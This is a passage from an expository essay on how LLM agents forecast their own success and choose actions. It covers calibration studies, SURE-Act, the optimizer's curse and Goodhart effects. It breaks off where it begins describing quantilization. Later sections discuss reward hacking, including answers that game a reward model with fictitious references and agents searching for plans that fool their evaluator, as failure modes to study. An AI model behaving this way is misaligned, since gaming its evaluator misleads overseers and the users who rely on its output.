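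The chance of success is harder to check, because a single attempt shows only whether the agent succeeded. So researchers compare many forecasts with their outcomes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Let c be a forecast of success, and let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The forecasts are *calibrated* if, for every value p,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

so that 70% of the attempts with a forecast of 70% succeed. The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result depends partly on how many bins they use. The *Brier score* avoids bins by averaging (c − Y)², so lower is better.

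*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose an agent succeeds at five out of ten tasks. One predictor gives every task a 50% chance of success. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help decide which tasks to attempt. A second predictor gives the successes 90% and the failures 80%. Its ECE is worse, at 0.45, and so is its Brier score, at 0.325 compared with 0.25, but its AUROC is 1. A user who learned to attempt only the tasks rated above 85% would choose exactly the five that succeed.

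Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer can record past forecasts and outcomes and fit a curve that converts each forecast into a more realistic one. If the curve always rises, it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it can't improve AUROC, which depends only on that order.

When an agent works in several steps, good forecasts for each step aren't enough to give a good forecast for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the example of two steps that each succeed with probability 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, and never succeeds if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

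### Agents that forecast their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, then forecast whether the first would succeed. Some forecasts used only the task description, while others used the finished change. In a third version, the prompt told the model to look for bugs before giving a number.

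| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast before the work | Forecast after the work | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The numbers in brackets are AUROCs, which measure how well the forecasts separated successes from failures. Few were much better than guessing would give, and every average forecast was far too high. If a successful change is worth 1 and a failed one −1, an agent that believed GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast of 73% would expect to gain 0.46 per task but would lose 0.30 on average.

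Seeing the finished work did not improve discrimination. AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it for all three models, though with 100 tasks, chance could explain each difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the model forecast a 45% chance of success before the work, citing the risk of not knowing the right setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing a tidy change, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the change failed.

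Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, but with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered forecasts almost equally on failed tasks (by 0.12) and successful ones (by 0.11), so it was about as useful as subtracting a constant from every forecast. Kaddour and colleagues got a much lower ECE, 0.01 instead of 0.30, by fitting a curve to the ordinary forecasts. With the other two models, forecasts fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, as they should, but these differences were also within the range of chance.

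Forecasts made during a task were no more reliable. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate. The forecast fell about as much on tasks that succeeded, and AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A controller that stopped the agent when its confidence fell would have abandoned many tasks that were going well.

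The earlier study *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite drift in related models. Ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of programming tasks, and gave a forecast after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. The drift may differ between the two studies because these models made forecasts about their own work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues showed the record to another copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion.

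The models in both studies now have successors, which may be better calibrated. On 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the last, but they found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models.

### Token probabilities and internal activity

A forecast can come from signals other than the model's reply. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared several such signals from three small coding models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on command-line, database and Python tasks. The researchers used the signals from each finished attempt to predict whether it had succeeded.

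Their simplest predictor used the average probability of the tokens. A second used how these probabilities changed over the attempt. A third, a probe, took the model's internal activity at the end of each action, averaged it over the attempt, compressed it to 64 numbers and turned those into a probability with logistic regression, a standard method. The researchers fitted each predictor on some attempts and tested it on others.

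Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC averaged 0.55 for token probabilities, 0.70 for their changes over time and 0.76 for the probe. Token probabilities probably do badly because they also depend on how many ways there are to phrase an answer.

The results also show that ECE can be misleading on its own. For one model's Python tasks, token probabilities had an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52. This predictor had learned little more than the average success rate. The probe had a worse ECE, 0.040, but a higher AUROC, 0.78.

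Probes add almost no computation, because the model produces the internal activity anyway. They need a set of attempts with known outcomes and access to that activity, which companies that sell a model as an online service rarely give. The probe that Mammen and colleagues tested used the whole attempt. It can help a controller decide whether to trust a result, but the tests don't show whether it could choose the next step.

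### Training confidence against outcomes

A developer can also train the model to state better forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for stating a confidence close to the eventual outcome of the task. The reward for each step was 1 − (c − Y)². If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

$$E[1 - (c - Y)^2] = 1 - p(1 - p) - (c - p)^2$$

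The model controls only the last term, which is smallest when c equals p, so it gets the most reward on average by stating the true probability. For example, if the chance of success is 20%, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, while stating 50% gives 0.75.

Training on recorded attempts raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in a set of text adventures, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in a simulated web shop. Much of this gain may reflect how long an attempt had lasted, because long attempts usually fail. A predictor that used only the step number and reply length reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* likewise found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a forecast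 based on the step number alone.

When the model trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so the model had mostly learned that it usually fails. The trained versions had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, compared with 0.054 for always stating 5.7%. The model's confidence did become somewhat better at separating successful attempts from failed ones, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

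The gain came from recognising which tasks were hard. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, training gave no clear improvement in ALFWorld, though it gave some in the early steps of the text adventures. Suppose the hotel assistant likewise forecasts a 30% chance of success because the request is difficult, and uses that number in the scores for searching, asking and answering. The forecast then cancels when the assistant compares the actions, just as a shared uncertainty term does. It can still help the assistant decide whether to hand the request to a person, but choosing a step requires knowing how the chance of success differs between steps.

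### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

When a model chooses its own actions, an accurate forecast helps only if the model uses it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one lost a dollar. The models could solve half of the tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

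The models' choices came close to following a threshold. They accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was above some level and declined them when it was below. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally good, so for a model that has won w dollars so far,

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1 - p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where p_T is the threshold and u is the utility of money. If a model with no winnings has a threshold of 70%, setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 makes u(−1) about −2.3, so losing a dollar counts 2.3 times as much as winning one. All the models turned out to be averse to risk. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decide roughly as expected utility recommends, but with probabilities that are too high.

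The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Part of their test was whether utility rises with money, but rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1 - p_T}{p_T}\,[u(w) - u(w-1)]$$

so any threshold between 0 and 1 produces a utility function that rises. A model that accepted 95% of contracts would also fit a very low threshold at least 95% of the time, whatever confidence it stated. And the models had to write the probability and the decision in the same reply, which makes it easy to match one to the other.

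Experience helped some of the models. After a few failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half and earned more, although its AUROC did not improve and its stated confidence fell only a little. In effect, it had raised its threshold for accepting to make up for its overconfidence. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment will have the higher average. For each case they used 16 separate prompts, three about probability and 13 about decisions. They then examined whether one underlying degree of belief could explain all 16 answers.

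The probability answers of the most capable models could mostly predict their decisions. A belief inferred from those answers ranked the decisions with an accuracy of about 0.8 to 0.95, on the same scale as AUROC. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

The researchers also described the same decision in three ways. If acting gains r when the event happens and loses 1 when it doesn't, then acting is better when pr > 1 − p, or

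$$p > \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

A model should therefore make the same choice whether it is given a bet at 4 to 1, a threshold of 20% or an instruction that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models in the test, came closest to the correct thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet. These results measure consistency, not accuracy, since a model can act consistently on a wrong belief. But Smolin and Wilder's results are better evidence than the contract experiment that stated probabilities guide capable models' choices.

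Models are much less reliable when they report how they weigh mistakes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models medical cases and had them diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, the models stated the probability of illness and how bad they considered a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The researchers also inferred the weights on these three outcomes that best explained the models' choices.

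| Model | Choices matching the costs it stated | Choices matching the costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same choices, but most of the gaps are too large for this alone to explain. If a designer asked one of these models for its weights and put them into a formula, the resulting agent would behave differently from the model.

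Telling the models which costs to use worked only partly. Their choices usually moved in the right direction, but GPT-5's moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of illness to the prompt to correct only the models' beliefs, but this also changed the costs that the choices implied, making the models less willing to defer.

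One way to avoid such inconsistency is to have the model supply the estimates and an ordinary program do the arithmetic. DeLLMa, a method from 2024, did this for decisions such as which crop to plant or which stock to buy. It prompted a language model to list the relevant unknowns and rate how likely each possibility was. It then had the model compare pairs of outcomes, converted the comparisons into utilities, and calculated each action's expected utility outside the model. The program always chooses the action with the highest calculated expected utility, but any errors in the model's probabilities and comparisons carry over into the calculation.

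### Trying every action from the same point

An ordinary record of an agent's work doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent asked a question and succeeded, for example, the record doesn't show whether searching would have worked as well. SURE-Act deals with this by trying every action from the same situation.

They used ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents use tools on behalf of a simulated user. At each decision point they followed three steps:

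1. They copied the environment once for every available action: asking the user, searching, making a change the agent could undo, or making one it couldn't.
2. In each copy they forced the agent to take that action for one turn, then let the same model finish the task freely.
3. They recorded whether the task succeeded (s), the interaction cost (c), and whether the agent made an irreversible change without the required permission (r), which they call a critical error.

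This gave 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points, covering 82 families of similar tasks. They combined each set of results into

$$y = s - \lambda c - \eta r$$

with both weights, λ and η, equal to 1. A small language model then learned to predict s, c and r from the last twelve turns of the conversation and a possible action. When SURE-Act runs, it predicts all three for every available action, applies the same formula and takes the argmax. If searching has predictions of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, it scores 0.35. If asking has predictions of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.05, it scores 0.25, so the agent searches.

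This formula estimates a clearly defined quantity, unlike Liu and colleagues' formula. If the predictions were accurate averages, the score would be the expected utility of taking the action once and then letting the agent continue as usual, with success worth 1 and a critical error −1. A success with a critical error is therefore worth no more than a harmless failure at the same cost.

Accurate predictions of each outcome don't guarantee the right choice. Suppose two actions are really worth 0.50 and 0.45. Predictions of 0.70 and 0.65 are each wrong by 0.20 but put the actions in the right order. Predictions of 0.46 and 0.49 are each wrong by only 0.04 and put them in the wrong order. The researchers therefore added a *ranking loss*, a penalty for getting differences between actions wrong. If action a did better than action b by g in the trial runs, and the predicted scores are Q_a and Q_b,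 the penalty is

$$\max\{0,\; g - (Q_a - Q_b)\}$$

On recorded decision points from task families the controller hadn't trained on, this raised the average utility of the chosen actions by 0.0309 compared with training on the outcomes alone. It helped in 250 of 330 splits of the 82 families into training and test sets.

### How one trial per action can teach the wrong order

The researchers ran each action only once per decision point, and a single run may not be typical. Suppose action a does better than action b by 1 with probability 0.6 and worse by 2 with probability 0.4. On average a is worse, because

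$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.2$$

But in most decision points of this kind, the training data will show a winning. If the controller predicts that a is better by d, for d between −2 and 1, the average ranking loss is

$$0.6(1 - d) + 0.4(2 + d) = 1.4 - 0.2d$$

This is lowest at d = 1, so the ranking loss trains the controller to prefer a. Collecting more decision points of the same kind wouldn't help, because a would still win 60% of them. *Agents' Last Doubt* proves more generally that this loss favours whichever action wins more often, however much worse that action does the rest of the time. The controller can therefore overrate an action that usually saves a little time but occasionally ruins the task.

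The other part of the training penalises squared errors in the predicted outcomes. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so this part pulls the prediction towards −0.2. The final prediction depends on the balance between the two parts. A more direct remedy is to run each action several times and compare the averages, but this multiplies the computation.

The researchers repeated the whole process three times. The controller's average advantage was similar each time, but the action identified as best changed at 345 of the 725 decision points that the repetitions had in common, or nearly half.

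A second data set, from τ²-bench, another tool-use benchmark, had a worse fault. The researchers stopped each trial after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark scored any unfinished conversation zero. Handing the user over to a person was the only action that always ended the conversation properly, and the trained controller chose it in all 6,771 test decisions. The researchers traced this to their labels and drew no conclusion about the controller.

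### What SURE-Act gained

The researchers compared eighteen ways of choosing actions, and only three beat always taking the best single action. SURE-Act gained the most, 0.0092, which is the 8.3% of the attainable improvement mentioned earlier. A cost-aware threshold on stated confidence gained 0.0024, and a rule combining several signals gained 0.0023. A threshold based on token probabilities lost 0.0094, and always asking lost 0.1648.

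On 89 new task families the gain disappeared, even though perfect choices would still have added 0.0377. The controller identified the best action there no better than chance. It also failed a direct test of when to ask the user. In each of 24 pairs of cases, a missing fact was available through the tools in one version and known only to the user in the other. The controller ranked looking it up above asking in both versions of every pair.

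SURE-Act nevertheless improved performance on complete tasks. On the new task families, it raised ToolSandbox's overall score by 0.0575 for a model with 4 billion parameters, its largest gain, and by 0.0216 and 0.0252 for models with 8 and 14 billion. The gains for the two smaller models are uncertain because resampling the task families gives ranges that include zero.

These gains depended on a rule that SURE-Act returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once it has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. SURE-Act raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the original families by 0.0344 with this rule, but lowered it by 0.0707 without it. The difference may come from the training data, in which each trial measured one forced action followed by the agent's normal behaviour. An agent overridden at almost every turn never returns to that behaviour, so the estimates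 no longer apply.

It isn't clear how much the learned scores contributed. In a separate comparison, SURE-Act raised the score by 0.0279, while a rule that forced one fixed action about as often as SURE-Act intervened raised it by 0.0082. The difference could be due to chance. There were also gains on new families, where the controller couldn't rank actions, which suggests that making the agent do an extra search early on may help whatever the scores are.

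SURE-Act's largest margins are also open to this doubt. It beat an adapted version of the rule from Calibrate-Then-Act by 0.1438, and one from SAGE-Agent, a question-asking system, by 0.1506. Both rules intervened at every decision point, mostly by asking the user a question, while SURE-Act intervened at about a fifth of them. Nobody tested the two rules with SURE-Act's stopping rule, so the margins don't show that SURE-Act's estimates are better.

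SURE-Act also raised the agent's critical error rate in every test where that rate was reported, including by 2.2 percentage points on the original families. The agent's overall score still rose because it completed more of the required steps.

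## Why does choosing the maximum favour overestimated actions?

SURE-Act estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the largest estimate. The chosen action's estimate is usually too high, even if the estimates are right on average, because overestimating an action makes it more likely to be chosen. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler show that anyone who relies on such estimates without correcting them should expect their choice to turn out worse than estimated.

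### How accurate estimates become optimistic

Suppose two actions are equally good, and the agent's estimate of each is either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its errors average zero. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the agent then picks an overestimated action. The estimate for its chosen action is therefore too high by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average.

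The size of the bias depends on how the errors are related. If both estimates rest on the same guess and so have the same error, the larger one is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. If one estimate is always too high when the other is too low, the larger one is always too high by 1.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. Let μ_a be the true value of action a and V_a an unbiased estimate of it. Let a* be the action with the highest estimate and b the action with the highest true value. Then:

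$$V_{a^*} - \mu_{a^*} \;\ge\; V_{a^*} - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The first step holds because no action is truly better than b, and the second because no action has a higher estimate than a*. Which action is b doesn't depend on the errors, so V_b − μ_b averages zero. The average overstatement on the left therefore can't be negative, and it is positive if errors ever put a worse action first.

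Smith and Winkler's basic example has three actions that are all truly worth 0. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The overstatement grows with the number of actions:

| Equally good actions | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
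| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The value for 100 comes from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The value for 1,000 comes from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024), which approximates the average for n actions as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. The average grows slowly with n and never exceeds √(2 ln n).

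If the five actions of Liu and colleagues' controller were equally good and the errors in its scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score would be about 0.12 too high on average. An agent that scored 1,000 equally good drafts of a message with the same accuracy would overrate the top one by about 0.32.

The overstatement is smaller when one action is clearly the best, because the agent then usually picks it for good reason. Smith and Winkler simulated three actions with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. A mistake in their program made the effect look too small, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the right figures:

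| Separation Δ | Average overstatement | Chance of picking the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of 1, less than half the correct value. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

### When overestimation changes the choice

An agent can overestimate its chosen action and still have chosen well. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the result, not bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally precise and nothing else distinguishes the actions, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

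*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how much of the apparent gain is real when a language-model system generates several changes to itself, measures each one and keeps the best. Suppose there are ten changes, and the true effects and measurement errors each have a variance of 1. The measured effects then have a variance of 2, so the best one appears to beat the average by 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. Half of this, 1.09, is real, because true differences account for half of the variance.

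This overestimation does harm when the agent compares the highest-scoring action with an option outside the list, such as doing nothing. Suppose ten actions would each lower utility by 1, and doing nothing is worth exactly 0. If the estimates have errors of standard deviation 1, the highest of the ten averages 0.54. The agent will act 82% of the time, losing 1 each time it does.

A cut-off can lead to overestimation even when there is only one option. Suppose a change makes a system worse by 1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 on average. A system that accepts every apparent improvement will therefore record an average gain of 0.53 when it accepts this change, though the true effect is a loss of 1.

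Unequal precision can also lead to a bad choice, because taking the maximum favours the actions that the agent knows least about. Suppose an agent has five familiar actions, each worth 1, which it can estimate with an error of about 0.1. It also has five unfamiliar actions, each worth −1, which it can estimate with an error of about 4. One of the unfamiliar actions will get the highest estimate about 83% of the time.

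*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) separates what a robot could gain by choosing from what it loses by choosing badly. A program called a verifier scores several candidate movements, and the robot makes the one with the highest score. Its average gain over a random candidate is

$$\text{gain} = \text{candidate opportunity} - \text{selection loss}$$

where the opportunity is how much better the best candidate is than the average one, and the loss is how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best. If three movements have success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, the opportunity is 30 percentage points. A verifier that picks the middle one loses all 30, so the robot would do as well by choosing at random. Generating more candidates increases the opportunity, but it also gives the verifier more chances to overrate a bad one.

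### Shrinking the estimates

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as evidence about the action's true value, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before estimating an action's value, the agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over what an action of that kind is worth. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the estimate, and ranks the actions by the average of each resulting distribution, called the *posterior mean*.

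If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², and the estimate V has an error variance of σ², the posterior mean is

$$E[\mu \mid V] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

This moves the estimate towards the prior mean, and moves less precise estimates further. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Action A has an estimate of 3 with error variance 4, and action B has an estimate of 2 with error variance 1.

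| Action | Estimate | Error variance | Share of the estimate kept | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **3** | 4 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | **1.0** |

The agent switches from A to B. With the same prior, an estimate of 4 for an unfamiliar action in the earlier example would shrink to 0.24, while an estimate of 1.1 for a familiar action would hardly change.

To see why this removes the curse, consider what each kind of average holds fixed. An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the errors that could occur for a given true value. But the agent selects an action by looking at the estimates, and this makes some errors more likely than others among the winners. A posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates that the agent actually has. Once those are fixed, so is the agent's choice a*, and therefore

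$$E[\mu_{a^*} \mid V] = \max_a E[\mu_a \mid V]$$

The agent gets what it expects on average, however many actions it compares.

An agent that maximises expected utility with correct probabilities avoids the curse because it already uses posterior means, but applying the same rule with a wrong prior does not prevent it. If the designer in the example set the prior variance to 9 instead of 1, A's estimate would shrink only to 2.08 and B's to 1.8, and the agent would choose A again. Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires these distributions and that the agent may have no good source for them. A developer with a record of past estimates and outcomes can fit a prior to it, as with the calibration curves described earlier, but only for the kinds of action in the record.

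A wrong model can be hard to detect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate and calibrated on historical data from random trials. The model is a straight line through the origin, so it predicts the best result at the highest level of treatment, where there are few historical data and the actual benefit is zero. Something similar could happen with a drug that helps more as the dose rises through the usual range but stops working above it. The errors barely affect the model's average accuracy because so few of the data come from that region, but the argmax selects the highest level of treatment because its predicted benefit is largest.

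Researchers can estimate a chosen action's value without this upward bias by using outcomes that played no part in choosing it. In the robot study, a reference method ran each candidate movement three times, using two runs to choose a movement and the third to evaluate it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) discusses a similar check, in which the test outcomes are reweighted to match what the chosen policy would do. These checks correct the estimated value but don't change which action is chosen. They also need outcomes from the chosen action, so setting aside part of the existing data helps little if the data contains few trials of that action.

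### When the score measures the wrong thing

The errors so far come from estimating a quantity that the designer really cares about. A hand-designed score adds another kind of error. Let V(a) now be what the designer cares about, S(a) the score that the formula would give with perfect inputs, and Ŝ(a) the score that the agent computes. Then:

$$\hat S(a) - V(a) = [\hat S(a) - S(a)] + [S(a) - V(a)]$$

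More data and better calibration can reduce the first bracket but not the second, because the agent already computes what the formula specifies. The argmax favours actions for which either bracket is large.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. Eliezer Yudkowsky combined this observation with the optimizer's curse and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. An agent that maximises a proxy tends to choose actions whose value to its designers is most overstated by the proxy, even if the agent isn't hostile. Making the agent unsure about its objective helps only if it is most unsure where the objective is wrong.

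Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so a high value partly reflects luck | The optimizer's curse with random errors |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for |
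| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal | A teacher raises pupils' marks by changing them |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The regressional mechanism is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, but it is fairly mild. If the goal and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, an action with a proxy value of 4 is worth 2 on average, which is half its score but still better than the average for an action with a proxy value of 3. With the other mechanisms, more selection can make the result worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and finally adversarial. A test in which an agent compares a few ordinary actions may therefore miss the more serious mechanisms.

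This effect is simple to study in language models. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N answers, and a second model trained to predict people's ratings, called a reward model, scores them. The user gets the highest-scoring answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that quality often improves at first as N rises, then declines.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these perfectly. The other 1% contain a trick, such as an impressive but fictitious reference, that earns a score above every honest answer. Their true quality is 0. The best of N answers is honest only if none of the N contains the trick, so its average quality is

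$$0.99^N \times \frac{N}{N+1}$$

The expected true value of the highest-scoring answer is about 0.50 when the user generates one answer, 0.82 for ten, 0.36 for a hundred and almost 0 for a thousand. The reward model scores 99% of answers correctly, but a user who generated a thousand and picked the highest-scoring one would almost always get a worthless answer.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the *hacking threshold* and develops methods to keep selection near it. In the example, the threshold is about ten answers. Finding it requires some information about true quality, since the reward model's own scores keep rising beyond it. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that combining several reward models also reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

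### Searching for plans that fool the evaluator

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argue that the problem becomes severe when an agent searches through very many plans. They consider an AI system with one part that comes up with plans and another that evaluates them. If the designers want a plan that produces many diamonds, for example, the evaluator predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the system carries out the plan with the highest prediction.

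An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. Turner and Baker think that any evaluator people could build would badly overrate some of them. A plan might contain text that confuses a human judge, or lead to a situation in which the program's definition of a diamond no longer works. If even one such error gives a plan a higher rating than every plan that isn't overrated, an exhaustive search will return an overrated plan. Improving the search makes this more likely. The agent doesn't have to tamper with any equipment, since the evaluator can be a calculation inside the agent that takes a plan and returns a number.

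Turner and Baker compare a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to rate him as hard-working. The children behave alike at first, but as they get cleverer, only the second has a reason to look for mistakes in his mother's judgement. Turner and Baker therefore recommend giving an AI system values of its own, such as caring about diamonds, and having it think of a few sensible plans instead of searching all possible plans for the one with the highest rating.

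Critics in the discussion that followed accept the danger but doubt that this alternative avoids it, because the process of instilling values in an agent can also go wrong. If the trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for diamonds and reward the agent for making them, it may learn to value the pictures and pursue them very effectively. Turner replies that an agent's values needn't be perfect, because an agent that cares about diamonds wants to avoid being fooled, whereas one that cares about ratings gains from fooling its evaluator. The critics answer that an agent with slightly wrong values has no reason to correct them.

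A short list of plans is only as safe as the process that generated it. Suppose an agent considers three plans, each the best of a separate set of 1,000 according to the same evaluator. Choosing the best of the three is then the same as choosing the best of 3,000. A model trained to write highly rated plans can produce the same kind of selection without listing the rejected plans.

The critics add that an evaluator only has to be right about the plans the agent can find, not every possible plan. Some also worry that agents that search less thoroughly will lose out to more thorough competitors. Turner answers that exhaustive search wastes effort, because the agent must defend its evaluator against the same bad plans it is looking for.

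I find the argument convincing against an unrestricted search with a fixed evaluator, the case it was written for. It doesn't show that instilled values are safer, since that depends on how well training works. It is also a weak objection to the hotel assistant choosing between answering, searching and asking. Turner and Baker accept that argmax is harmless over a list of options the designer has already approved. But if the same assistant scored every possible wording of its reply, it would be searching the kind of space they describe.

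### Satisficing and weighted random choice

Several rules use scores without always taking the highest. The next table applies some of them to the example where 1% of answers contain a trick. For the weighted rule, it assumes the trick scores only slightly above 1.

| Rule | Chance of a trick answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Take a random answer | 1% | 0.50 |
| Take the best of 10 | 9.6% | 0.82 |
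| Take the best of 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| Take the first answer that scores at least 0.9 | 9.2% | 0.86 |
| Choose at random in proportion to score | 2% | 0.65 |
| Choose at random from the top 10% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Choose at random from the top 1% | 100% | 0 |

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that is good enough, which gives up any improvement beyond the threshold. Any answer that scores above 0.9 satisfies the rule, so the result in the table also depends on how the agent searches. An agent that searched for the highest score would satisfy the rule with a trick answer every time. For a more capable agent, building or hiring a maximiser might be an effective way to reach a threshold.

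Ben-Haim describes a version of satisficing that takes uncertainty into account. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value c and chooses the option that would still reach it despite the largest error. If s is the typical size of the error, an option's *robustness* is

$$\frac{V - c}{s}$$

Action A from the earlier example has an estimate of 3 and a typical error of 2, and B has an estimate of 2 and a typical error of 1. If the minimum is 0, A's robustness is 1.5 and B's is 2, so the agent chooses B, as it did with the Bayesian method. If the minimum is 1.5, A's robustness is 0.75 and B's is 0.5, so the agent chooses A. The method needs no prior, but the choice depends on the minimum, which someone has to set.

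Choosing at random in proportion to score, as some game characters do, lowers quality a lot because weak options are still chosen fairly often. It also gives poor protection against extreme errors. If the trick scored 100 instead of about 1, it would appear in 67% of the chosen answers, and average quality would fall to 0.22. The other rules in the table would give the same results as before, since they depend only on which answers rank higher or pass the threshold.

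### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed *quantilization* to limit the harm that a faulty score can do. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method, which has three steps:

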